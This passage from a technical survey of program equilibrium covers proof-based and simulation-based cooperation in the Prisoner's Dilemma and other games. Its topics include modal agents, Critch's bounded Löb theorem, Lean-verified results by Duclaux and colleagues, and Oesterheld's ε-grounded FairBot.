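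Even if we ignore such rewards and punishments and ask only whether a program makes the right decision in each match, no modal agent can do so against both FairBot and JustBot. JustBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. The best result against FairBot is 2, from mutual cooperation, and a program that cooperates with FairBot can get 3 from JustBot by defecting against it. A program that compares source code can easily do both, but a modal agent can't, because JustBot is behaviourally equivalent to FairBot.

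WaitFairBot shows that every modal agent also has limited powers of prediction. There is one version for each number K, with the formula

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p)

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The first part means that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA+K is consistent, the first part makes no difference to what WaitFairBot does, but it does affect what others can prove about it. In a table, the first part is false from level 0 to level K, so WaitFairBot defects at all those levels, exactly as DefectBot does.

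Now take any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot. Its action in that match settles at some level n. Choose K larger than n:

1. Up to level K, X's opponent acts just like DefectBot, so X's actions are the same as in the match with DefectBot. X therefore defects at level K.
2. WaitFairBot can first cooperate at level K+1, but only if X cooperated at level K. X did not, so WaitFairBot defects.
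3. A box that has become false stays false, so WaitFairBot also defects at all later levels.

X gets at most 1, although WaitFairBot would have cooperated with a program that provably cooperated. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) gets 2 against this WaitFairBot but fails against a version with a larger K. Barasz and colleagues only sketched their proof, in a footnote, because the full proof had made the section too long.

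Some readers of LaVictoire's post wondered whether a program should cooperate when it can't prove anything about a complicated opponent. Others replied that owners could then write defecting programs that nobody can analyse. One reader objected that defecting in such cases means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The answer was that a sophisticated program can still make its response to a particular opponent easy to prove. A variant of FairBot that searches through stronger and stronger systems, for instance, stops as soon as it finds a proof in a weak one, so FairBot and PrudentBot can both cooperate with it.

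### Weaker standards

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a positive result for a version of Slepnev's agent that faces a fixed problem instead of an opponent. If the payoff depends only on the action the agent returns and the problem can be written in provability logic, the agent chooses the best action as long as it searches for proofs in PA+n for a large enough n.

This doesn't carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent such as FairBot responds to what PA can prove about an action. At level 0 every box is true, so a modal agent takes the same action there against every opponent. If that action is D, PA can't prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. If it is C, PA can't prove that the agent defects against anyone, so an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves the agent defects against it will defect. No modal agent can therefore get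 both opponents to cooperate, though each of them cooperates with some modal agent.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* evaluates pairs of programs, rather than single ones, by whether they form a *strong Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies alone, and no group of players can switch together in a way that benefits all its members. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by moving together from defection to cooperation. FairBot and PrudentBot form one in the program game between modal agents. This supports choosing either program against the other, but it doesn't settle which to submit against an unknown opponent.

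Barasz and colleagues leave open whether modal agents have a natural, nontrivial standard of optimality that some program meets. They suggest looking beyond modal agents, for instance at a program that cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that no one can exploit that opponent. A more pessimistic comment at the end of Arbital's page expresses doubt that any deeply useful form of optimality exists for modal agents.

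Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal version of this argument. The argument is weaker for the program that protects CooperateBots, since someone could have an ordinary reason to submit it.

| Condition for cooperating | Cooperates with | What it loses |
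|---|---|---|
| None (CooperateBot) | Everyone | Gets 0 from DefectBot |
| PA proves that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot | Gets 2 instead of 3 from CooperateBot |
| FairBot's condition, and PA proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot | Neither FairBot, PrudentBot nor its own copy | Gets 1 instead of 2 from each of these |
| The same, with PA+1 for the second proof (PrudentBot) | FairBot, PrudentBot | Gets 1 instead of 2 from the □□p program and from protectors of CooperateBot |
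| The same, with a higher PA+n for the second proof | FairBot, PrudentBot, the □□p program | Gets 1 instead of 2 from protectors of CooperateBot and from WaitFairBot with a large K |
| FairBot's condition, and PA proves that the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | CooperateBot, FairBot, its own copy | Gets 2 instead of 3 from CooperateBot, and 1 instead of 2 from PrudentBot |

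## Limiting the proof search so that the program halts

So far FairBot and its variants have searched for proofs without a limit. Bounded FairBot gives up after the strings of at most k symbols:

```
FairBot_k(opponent_source):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot_k:
            return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

There are finitely many such strings, so the program halts against every opponent and needs no oracle. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable, whatever the value of k.

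The rest of FairBot_k's behavior depends on k. No proof about two programs fits into 10 symbols, so FairBot₁₀ defects against everyone, including CooperateBot and its own copy. We can't use the proof that two unlimited FairBots cooperate to show whether FairBot_k cooperates with its own copy when k is larger. Let P be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". Löb's theorem starts from □P → P, where the proof of P may have any length, but a proof longer than k symbols does not make FairBot_k cooperate. The argument against mutual defection no longer works either, because if a k-limited search fails, PA can prove that it fails by checking every string of at most k symbols, whereas PA can never prove that an unlimited search for a PA proof fails.

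### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, solved this by treating k as a variable and proving one statement about all large k at once. Let S be PA or an extension of it that writes numbers in binary, so that writing k takes about log k symbols (all logarithms here are to base 2). The theorem involves these quantities:

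- p[k] is a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k".
- f(k) is the limit on the length of the proof that would make p[k] true. For FairBot_k it is k itself.
- e(k) is the *proof expansion function*, the cost of checking a proof inside S. If P has a proof of k symbols, then S can verify that proof, and so prove □ₖP, in at most e(k) symbols.
- k₁ and k₂ are thresholds.

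Critch allows e to be any increasing computable function. Critch and colleagues take the simpler case in which e(k) is a constant times k, because real proof checkers need time proportional to the length of the proof. In that case, f must be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k. The theorem is then:

**If S proves that □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for every k > k₁, then there is a k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k > k₂.**

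Critch and colleagues define the condition on f slightly too weakly, requiring f(k) to exceed only *some* multiple of log k. A proof of p[k] has to contain p[k], which takes about log k symbols to write. If f(k) were a tiny fraction of log k, no proof would fit within the limit. The implication would then hold trivially, and the theorem would yield p[k] even when p[k] is false. This doesn't affect their results, which only use k and k/2 as limits.

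The proof follows that of Löb's theorem, with a count of symbols added. It uses a function g(k) that grows faster than log k and much more slowly than f(k). If f(k) is k and checking takes linear time, g(k) can be the square root of k.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ[k] that S proves equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]".
2. Suppose ψ[k] does have such a proof. S can verify it in e(g(k)) further symbols. Together, the proof and its verification yield a proof of p[k]. Writing out k along the way adds a multiple of log k, and the total is still below f(k) when k is large.
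3. S can carry out step 2 itself. It therefore proves that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p[k] has one of at most f(k) symbols.
4. By the theorem's assumption, p[k] is then true. So S proves "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p[k]". This is equivalent to ψ[k], so S proves ψ[k] for all large k.
5. Step 4 gives a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k, so for large k the result fits within g(k) symbols. S can verify this too.
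6. From steps 4 and 5, S proves p[k] for every k above some threshold k₂.

In step 5, the proof's length grows with log k and the limit grows faster, so a big enough limit always leaves room for the proof.

To apply the theorem to FairBot_k against a copy of itself, let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. S can prove from the source code that if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. So for every k above k₂, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of this match, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect.

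### Programs with different limits

Two bounded FairBots with very different limits may fail to cooperate. Suppose one has a limit of 1,000 symbols, and the other's limit is a number n with more than 1,000 binary digits. Any sentence about the second program has to include n, so every proof of such a sentence is longer than 1,000 symbols. The first program therefore defects. The second is unexploitable, so it defects too.

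Critch avoids this by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let |X| be the length of X's source and G an increasing function. A program A_k is *G-fair* if S proves, for every opponent X,

□_{k+G(|X|)}[X(A_k) = C] → [A_k(X) = C]

A_k cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and the limit on proof length is higher for longer opponents. If G grows fast enough to cover the resources needed to check proofs, then any two G-fair programs A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all sufficiently large m and n, even if they share no code.

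Suppose the two limits are equal. A proof that both programs cooperate can be split into a proof about each, with a few extra symbols. Each program then finds the proof it needs and cooperates. S can prove this implication from the definition of G-fairness, so both programs cooperate by the bounded Löb theorem.

The definition of G-fairness doesn't restrict what a program does when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, so CooperateBot is G-fair even though DefectBot exploits it. PrudentBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

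CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, shows why S has to *prove* the implication. The implication is true for CupodBot, because if S proves that an opponent cooperates with CupodBot and S is sound, then S has no proof that this opponent defects, so CupodBot cooperates. But S cannot prove the implication for all k. If it could, CupodBot would be G-fair and two copies would cooperate, whereas by the bounded Löb theorem they defect for large k, just as they do without a limit.

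### The cost of searching

With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100. A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need about 5 × 10¹²⁹ seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The Python code of Critch and colleagues uses 100 printable characters, which raises the number of strings of that length to 10²⁰⁰. A formal proof is usually much longer than 100 symbols. Bounded FairBot always halts, but with any useful length limit, nobody could wait for it to try every string.

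Critch and colleagues point out that if the first string on the list is the proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate, both programs finish far sooner, in a tiny fraction of a second. The proof of the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs try the strings. A player can safely accept a suggested proof from anyone, even the opponent, because the program still checks it before cooperating.

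The suggested proof has to describe the two programs as their owners wrote them, so a proof prepared for one pair may not work for another. Critch and colleagues therefore expect practical versions to need heuristic search, which tries promising steps first, as in the proof assistants HOL and Coq. They conjecture that two such programs could find a proof and cooperate on an ordinary present-day computer. They list this conjecture, together with the question of how different the two implementations could be, as one of their ten open problems.

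These shortcuts help only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k must still try every string before it defects. Its owner could make it defect after a few suggested strings fail, and it would remain unexploitable. But the bounded Löb theorem requires that S prove that the program cooperates if *any* proof of at most f(k) symbols exists, and this is not true of a program that checks only a few strings. The same problem arises for a heuristic search that might miss a proof.

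### Cooperating on a condition

A limit has the opposite effect on CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues call CUPOD. With a limit of 10 symbols, it cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof, defects, and gets 1. A longer search protects CupodBot from DefectBot, but it also lets two CupodBots prove that they will defect against each other.

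Another of their designs is CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC_k(opponent_source):
    if S proves "if CIMCIC_k cooperates, then the opponent cooperates"
       in at most k symbols:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k. A short proof that both cooperate would, with a few more symbols, become a proof of the "if ... then" sentence that each needs, so it would make both cooperate. Mutual cooperation then follows from the bounded Löb theorem. CIMCIC and bounded FairBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

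Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot. Let A be "CIMCIC cooperates" and B be "the opponent cooperates", so that A ↔ □(A → B). If PA proves A → B, it also proves A and therefore B, as with Payor's program. Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves A → B. With a limit, the two programs can differ when a proof barely fits, because these extra steps add symbols to the proof.

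Critch and colleagues also describe a program that acts at random. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. If k is large and q is at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81. In the independent case each player gets 1.9 on average, slightly less than the 2 each would get if both always cooperated. The program can get 0, because an opponent that usually cooperates may still defect.

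DIMCID is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In one of their worked examples, Critch and colleagues state that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong:

1. Suppose S has a short proof that DIMCID defects against some opponent.
2. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so S can also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects". The second half of the sentence makes no difference.
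3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
4. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID does defect when k is large.

The argument never uses the opponent's code, so against any given opponent, DIMCID defects once the search limit is large enough. It scores 3 against CooperateBot. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, which announced the bounded theorem, had reported the same behaviour in IndignationBot, which defects against CooperateBot and every other opponent.

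The refutation also settles one of the open problems from 2022, which asked what bounded FairBot (FairBot_k) and DIMCID do against each other. DIMCID defects, so FairBot_k cannot find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, and therefore defects too.

### Exchanging the two actions

Another of those problems was FairBot_k against CupodBot_k. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates, as they do when the proof search has no limit. They saw a gap in one argument for this, which is that the programs are mirror images, so they must take opposite actions, and FairBot_k can't be the one that is exploited. The gap is that exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that the programs use.

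Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by building a formal system in which the exchange is harmless. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, for the two actions. One extra axiom says that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which:

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0)

They include two versions of this axiom, the second with the two alternatives swapped, so exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

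A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which stays the same when c_C and c_D are exchanged. A sentence about FairBot_k would therefore still be about FairBot_k after the exchange, when it should be about CupodBot_k. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program by the smaller of the two programs' code numbers, together with an instruction for filling in the actions. The two names have c_C and c_D in opposite orders, so exchanging the constants turns one program's name into the other's.

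The outcome now follows:

1. Exchanging the actions turns FairBot_k into CupodBot_k and CupodBot_k into FairBot_k.
2. A search and its exchanged version succeed or fail together, because the proofs have the same length. Exchanging the actions in both programs therefore exchanges the actions they take.
3. So if FairBot_k cooperates, CupodBot_k defects, and if FairBot_k defects, CupodBot_k cooperates.
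4. FairBot_k is unexploitable, which rules out the first case.

FairBot_k therefore defects and gets 3, while CupodBot_k cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k, whereas results that use the bounded Löb theorem hold only for k above some threshold.

The outcome of this match doesn't depend on the special design of S that makes the proof lengths equal. Suppose the exchange made proofs longer, and suppose FairBot_k found a proof that CupodBot_k cooperates. The exchange would turn it into a proof, perhaps longer than k symbols, that FairBot_k defects. Since S is sound, FairBot_k would defect. But the proof it found makes it cooperate, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that CupodBot_k's search fails.

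The argument does need S to leave open which action is 0 and which is 1. A more ordinary system would fix this, for instance with c_C = 0. A proof could then use c_C = 0 as an axiom, and the exchange would turn that axiom into the false statement c_D = 0. Soundness would still prevent FairBot_k from being exploited, but it would not rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection:

- For mutual cooperation, FairBot_k would need a proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot_k's search fails.
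- For mutual defection, CupodBot_k would need a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k's search fails.

So Duclaux and colleagues settled the match for their own system S, but not for every system that meets the assumptions of Critch and colleagues. In the other systems, the conjecture holds unless one of the programs can prove, within its own limit, that an equally long search fails.

### Proving that a limited search fails

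A k-limited search that fails does have a proof of its failure, since S can check every string in turn. But such a proof may be longer than the number of strings, which for k = 100 is already above 10¹⁴⁷. Duclaux and colleagues use an "anti-diagonal" program to show that k symbols are not always enough:

```
AntiBot_k(opponent_source):
    if S proves "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k"
       in at most k symbols:
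        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Suppose AntiBot_k plays its own copy. If its search succeeded, it would cooperate even though S had proved that it defects, which is impossible if S is sound. So the search fails and AntiBot_k defects. The sentence it was searching for is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails needs only a few routine steps to become a proof that AntiBot_k defects. If the resulting proof fit within k symbols, AntiBot_k would find it and cooperate. So not every failed k-limited search has a proof of failure short enough to leave room for those steps.

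Other failed searches might have shorter proofs of failure, but each would also show that S is consistent up to a certain length, because a short enough proof of 0 = 1 would lead to a proof of whatever the program is looking for. Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction in at most n symbols. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, but nobody knows how long the shortest proof is. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that it has at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, who call this the *bounded consistency problem*, it is still open whether about n symbols are enough.

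Some matches depend on the answer. Duclaux and colleagues' CupodTrollBot runs a k-limited search for a proof that its opponent is, word for word, CupodBot_k. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot_k, the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot_k should cooperate too, but only if it can prove within k symbols that a k-limited search fails. If it can, both players get 2. If not, FairBot_k defects, and its player gets 3 while CupodTrollBot's gets 0.

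CupodTrollBot causes this uncertainty by using an unnecessary proof search. If it compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, a short proof would show that it cooperates with FairBot_k. The equal limits also matter, because a FairBot with a much larger limit than its opponent's can check the failed search string by string.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out the matches between twelve programs with a common large limit, counting each program's match against its own copy. They settled 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem, among them CupodBot_k against CIMCIC_k, another open problem of 2022. CupodBot_k never exploits anyone, which leaves three possible outcomes:

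| What the programs can prove in k symbols | CupodBot_k | CIMCIC_k |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC_k proves that its own cooperation implies CupodBot_k's | C | C |
| CIMCIC_k fails to prove this, but CupodBot_k proves that CIMCIC_k defects | D | D |
| Both searches fail | C | D |

Each of the first two rows requires a proof of consistency about as short as the limit. When their calculations need a definite outcome, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no proof that short exists, which gives the last row. They then check what changes if one does. Without limits, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot, so the outcome is also the one in the last row.

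Critch and colleagues also asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues give a program that searches S for both of PrudentBot's proofs, each with at most k symbols. It exploits CooperateBot. But to cooperate with FairBot_k or a copy of itself, it must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a k-limited search fails. Under their usual assumption, no such proof fits within k symbols, so the program defects against both and each player gets 1. If the proof does fit, each player gets 2. So the program exists, but nobody knows whether it does what PrudentBot was designed to do.

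A program could look for the second proof in S+1, which is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues write that with limits there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit, but this is true of their library because every program there searches in S. S+1 has a single proof, covering all k, that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, just as PA+1 proves this for the unlimited FairBot. Applying the proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, so it fits within the limit for large k. The same argument shows that PrudentBot's copy defects against DefectBot, since the copy also cooperates with DefectBot only if S proves that DefectBot cooperates. S can verify that these proofs exist, so the second condition is met, and the bounded Löb theorem then gives mutual cooperation between PrudentBot and FairBot_k and between PrudentBot and its copy.

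The last of the ten open problems adds a third action, "encroach", to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who encroaches gets 4 against a cooperator, who gets −2, and 2 against a defector, who gets −1. If both players encroach, each gets 0. Critch and colleagues want a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it finds a proof of mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. The program starts its second search only if the first fails, so a proof that it defects must include a proof that the first search fails. Critch and colleagues don't see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem here.

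### The check in Lean

Arguments that depend on exact proof lengths are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their proofs in Lean. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of it over about two months, using definitions and statements that the human authors designed. Lean checks every proof the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it.

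But Lean can't check whether the definitions capture their intended meaning. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that all the results depend on, including those of proof length, the bounded box and the rules for running a program. To trust the results, a reader has to check these ten and also trust Foundation, an existing Lean library for logic that the work builds on.

By far the largest part of the work, about 96,000 lines, concerns the proof expansion function. Critch and colleagues had assumed that S can verify a k-symbol proof in a constant times k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16 in k. The weaker bound is enough because the proof of the bounded Löb theorem verifies only proofs much shorter than the limit.

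It may put the guaranteed threshold very high. Suppose e(k) is k¹⁶ and g(k) is (log k)². Verifying a proof of g(k) symbols then takes (log k)³² symbols, which stays below k only once k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold could be much lower, since the degree 16 is only an upper bound. Critch and colleagues list finding the proof length that each search needs as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues show that thresholds exist without calculating them. The Lean code proves what each program would do if somebody could run it to the end, but it doesn't run any of the proof searches.

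## Predicting the other program without proofs

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it, which needs no formal system. MirrorBot does this, but two MirrorBots simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress with a program that occasionally cooperates without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
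        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

This is *ε-grounded FairBot*. Its owner chooses the probability ε in advance.

### How the chain of simulations ends

Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.1. The first copy cooperates immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs the second copy, which either cooperates immediately or runs the first copy again, and so on. The chain goes beyond n runs only if none of the first n stops, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Counting the first run, its average length is

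1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + ... = 1/ε

or ten runs in this case. Only about one chain in 38,000 goes beyond 100 runs.

The last program in the chain cooperates without running anything, and every program above it copies that action. Both players therefore get 2, however long the chain is.

Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round, although the players play the game only once. He extends the method to other two-player games and proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of the repeated-game strategies they are based on.

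Only one of the two programs has to stop at random. MirrorBot is ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0. When it plays a version with a positive ε, every second run in the chain has a chance of stopping, so the match ends and both cooperate.

### Equilibrium and exploitation

With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the opponent cooperates. Suppose an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability p. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability p. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is

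(1 − p) + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

DefectBot has p = 0 and gets 1 + 2ε, while an opponent that always cooperates gets 2. If 0 < ε ≤ 1/2, the opponent's payoff never falls as p rises, so no program can get more than 2 and two copies are a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the upper limit on ε to 2/3.

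The argument assumes that a program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If a program could work this out, say from the computer's clock, it could cooperate when simulated and defect in the actual match, and it would get 3.

Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and gets 0 when it does. A smaller ε makes this rarer but lengthens the chain of simulations:

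| ε | Average runs per chain, against a copy | DefectBot's average payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's average against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Opponents that act at random exploit ε-grounded FairBot more often. If the opponent flips a coin, its flip in the simulation is independent of its flip in the actual match, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects in slightly more than a quarter of matches.

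ε-grounded FairBot cooperates much more often than FairBot with an opponent that nearly always cooperates. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says it is unclear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. FairBot cannot prove that such an opponent cooperates, so it always defects, and the opponent's average payoff is 0.05. With ε = 0.1, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 95.5% of the time, and the opponent's average payoff is 1.96.

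### Simulation against proof

If one player submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits FairBot, both programs cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this with Löb's theorem. Let

- A be "FairBot cooperates",
- B be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, whatever its random choice".

PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A, from FairBot's source code.
2. A → B, because ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot.
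3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. B, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and so does its opponent. Oesterheld explains that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is essentially like playing against a copy of oneself.

PA has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats the random program as an ordinary one with an extra input, an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, the program cooperates immediately when the first three bits are 0. A proof in PA only has to cover two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't. It does not have to show that a chain of simulations ends with probability 1, which would be harder.

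CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. When the opponent is ε-grounded FairBot, this implication follows directly from the opponent's code, as in line 2, so CIMCIC can prove it without Löb's theorem and cooperates.

PrudentBot has to be changed because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The original PrudentBot would defect against ε-grounded FairBot and get 1 + 2ε on average, while ε-grounded FairBot would get 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. (One proposition in the note misclassifies the case θ = 1 − ε, but its proof and the main theorem have it right.) PrudentBot's owner has to choose θ without knowing the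 opponent's ε, and θ = 0.9 works for any ε up to 0.1.

With a suitable θ and ε, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four.

The random stop even helps against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. FairBot exploits CupodBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates whatever its opponent does, so there is no proof that it always defects. CupodBot therefore cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot copies it, and both players get 2.

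These results don't account for running time. ε-grounded FairBot can be written without a proof search, but to simulate bounded FairBot it has to run bounded FairBot's whole search. If that search tries every string in turn, it would take far too long to be practical.

### Simulating more than one program

With three players, a program may need to know what both of the others do. The obvious extension of ε-grounded FairBot simulates both of them with probability 1 − ε. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that this brings back the problem of endless simulation. Each run now starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Let x be the probability that the whole tree of simulations ends. Either the first run stops, or both of the trees it starts must end, so

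x = ε + (1 − ε)x²

For ε below 1/2, the solution that applies is x = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, x is 1/9, so eight out of nine runs never end.

Simulating one of the other players at random is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program can copy whichever player it simulates, because defecting punishes everyone. Random simulation doesn't work if a program has to punish one particular player. The simulated player may be defecting only because it simulated the third player and got a defection, and the program can't tell which of them defected first.

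Cooper and colleagues solve the halting problem by making each program choose its depth before it simulates anyone. In their first version, all the programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, the program plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened lists, with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program of the same design then gets a smaller count.
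4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its action accordingly.

The counts fall at every level, so the simulations end. A simulated program can't detect that its list has been shortened. The number of simulations still multiplies from level to level, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though every match ends with probability 1. But most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the average time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

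With shared random numbers, these programs can reach any outcome that the folk theorem for program games allows, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. Some of these outcomes require the players to coordinate their random choices, which they can do by using the shared numbers.

### What separate random numbers rule out

Simulation generally reaches fewer outcomes if each program has its own random numbers, but it loses little in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is such a game because each player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the opponent cooperates. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games simulation can still reach any payoffs that independent choices can produce, again if each player gets strictly more than the others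 could hold that player down to.

A trust game shows what can go wrong elsewhere. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4 and keeps $2. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulated program is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, player 2 gets

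(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

on average. This is 2 when q = 0 but 2.25 when q = 1/4, so occasional greed pays. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the average becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2.

Player 1 can run two simulations here because player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and runs no simulations itself. Cooper and colleagues' standard program also uses several simulations, but a deviating opponent can base its action on a random number that is the same in all of them. Every simulation then shows the same action, so checking more of them gives no new information.

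Other outcomes are out of reach for every simulation-based program with separate random numbers, provided no program threatens to run forever. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get 0.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.
- One lawyer alone cannot stop a defector.

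To punish a defector with lawyers, two pirates must hire them at the same time. Defecting gains 4 if it goes unpunished and loses 1 if both others hire lawyers. Each program's random numbers determine how deep its simulations go, and it can notice only defections that happen at smaller depths than its own. Now suppose that programs of this kind could keep all three pirates cooperating:

1. Let t be the largest number for which pirate 1's depth is at least t with probability 3/4 or more. Suppose pirate 1 defects at all depths from t up.
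2. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 must have a depth of at least t + 1 with probability 3/4 or more.
3. But pirate 2 could defect at those depths too. To deter this, pirate 1 must have a depth of at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more.
4. This contradicts the choice of t.

The others cannot punish pirate 1 by defecting instead, because pirate 1 still gets 14 pieces for each defection. Defecting three-quarters of the time therefore earns pirate 1 at least 10.5 pieces on average. With a shared list of random numbers, both punishers can notice the same defections and hire lawyers together, so full cooperation is possible.

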